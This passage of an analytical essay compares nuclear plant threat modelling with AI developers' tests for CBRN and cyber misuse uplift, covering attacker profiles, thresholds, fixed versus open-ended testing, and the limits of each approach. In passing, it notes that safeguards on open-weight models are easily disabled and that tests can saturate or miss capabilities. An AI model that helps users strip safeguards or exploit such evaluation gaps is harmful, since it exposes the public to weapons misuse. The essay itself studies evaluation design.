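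In other respects, AI could give attackers capabilities outside the profile. Lackner and Kara mention attackers who use a model to write code that disables a plant's intrusion detection during a physical assault. The DBT includes cyberattacks, but outsiders can't tell how capable an attacker it describes. The NRC could also underestimate a small group that a model had made unusually competent if it screens capabilities by looking at what terrorists have already done, as it did in 2003.

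According to the Forum, AI developers struggle to design realistic tests or set meaningful thresholds because much of the information about threat scenarios and plants' weaknesses is sensitive or classified. The Forum lists shared threat models as future work and thinks nuclear experts can describe credible scenarios without revealing sensitive details. RAND's published categories of cyber attacker suggest that a useful attacker profile doesn't have to be secret. Nuclear experts could, for instance, write one for an invented plant.

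The nuclear part of the experiment by Gupta and colleagues confirmed no material uplift, but its participants could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. The DBT assumes a well-trained team, so we can learn little from the result about what a model would add to such a team's abilities.

Lackner and Kara expect responsibility to be shared but to fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community, partly because attackers can easily disable the safeguards on models whose weights are public. They want plants to prepare for an "AI-enhanced adversary" and say a static checklist can't keep up. The Forum is less sure which industry is best placed to act, but suggests testing plants' defences may be more useful than testing models, since the main obstacle for attackers is obtaining the material. That conclusion would suit the Forum's members, and the two documents aren't independent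 evidence for it because both draw on the same workshops, which the Forum funded.

### Where the comparison with nuclear plants fails

A cautious nuclear regulator can specify a stronger attacker, because a plant that can defeat ten trained attackers can usually defeat five similar ones. AI developers have no equivalent option, because test results for the weakest or strongest actor may not hold for the others. A model that helps novices little may help specialists a lot, and a model that greatly expands what a student can do may be of no use to a state laboratory.

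The tests also produce different kinds of evidence. A mock attack rehearses most of the event that the plant's security is meant to prevent, with real guards at the real site. Nobody can safely rehearse making a biological weapon, so testers use puzzles, written plans and expert opinions, which resemble the real event less closely.

Stopping 99% of attacks gives less protection when there are more attackers. A nuclear plant that did so would be very well defended, since attacks on nuclear plants are rare. But suppose 100 million people use an AI model, and one in a million of them wants to use it for an attack. If each of those 100 people tries once with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. They can also choose targets all over the world, whereas the NRC assesses the defence of one site at a time.

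AI models change much faster than nuclear plants. The NRC tests each power plant every three years, against an attacker profile whose main revisions since 2001 came in 2003 and 2007. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. Tests become outdated at a similar pace. In September, Anthropic classed its test of political influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the model's scores seemed to have reached the most the test could measure. Gekker and colleagues advise developers to estimate how long a test suite will stay useful when they design it.

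The state is responsible for attackers beyond the DBT, but no comparable arrangement covers the misuse scenarios that an AI developer leaves out. The closest equivalent is the developer's general safeguards. Anthropic's include automated filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, intelligence about attackers and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Like the mitigation plans for fires and explosions, these safeguards may help in situations nobody predicted, but only while the developer controls access to the model.

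### The case for fixed scenarios

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to keep fixed scenarios. If the actor, tasks and scoring stay the same, a developer can compare a new model with the previous one. Gupta and colleagues argue that studies of CBRN uplift have been hard to compare because each used its own definition of a non-expert, range of threats and rule for what counts as uplift. Fixing these in advance also makes it harder for a company to reinterpret an unwelcome result. Gekker and colleagues similarly want people to argue about thresholds while designing a test, not after the results arrive.

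Thresholds can also trigger action before the evidence is complete. OpenAI defines "High" biological and chemical capability by meaningful help to a novice, and it treated its ChatGPT agent as having this capability without definitive evidence that the agent gave such help. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the saved model and more monitoring.

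OpenAI's Critical threshold also avoids the problem of choosing an actor, because a model that can do the whole job would help almost any user. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The model in the five-step example helps with only three steps, so it would not qualify, even though it gives the specialist a 59% chance of success.

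### Adding actors and open-ended tests

Anthropic's experience supports testing for several kinds of actor. Without a second scenario, it might not have asked how much Mythos 5 would help a well-resourced team. It also ran an exercise in which five teams of biologists, each biologist working with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of them on every measure. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the exercise suggests that the model can make up for much of a team's lack of specialist knowledge, which a multiple-choice test would probably not reveal.

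In open-ended expert testing, specialists look for dangerous uses without a fixed list of tasks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for identifying risks that the existing literature has missed. But the results are hard to turn into a decision, as the chemists' disagreement over Mythos 5.1 illustrates. Gupta and colleagues accept that such testing can reveal a danger, but say it can't establish by itself whether a model helps a whole population of users. Developers could use open-ended testing to find new scenarios and then write fixed tests for them.

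*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November system card, describes a similar difficulty with the company's newer team exercises. Graders estimated that submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for those made with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what number would have been high enough and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

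Raman and colleagues also advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety. In the five-step example, lowering the limit from 10% to 5% would have stopped the release, because the novice reaches 6.6%. But if novices had no chance on one of the two steps where the model doesn't help, their overall chance would stay at 0% however much it helped with the others. The model would then pass however low the limit was, even though the specialist's chance would still be 59%.
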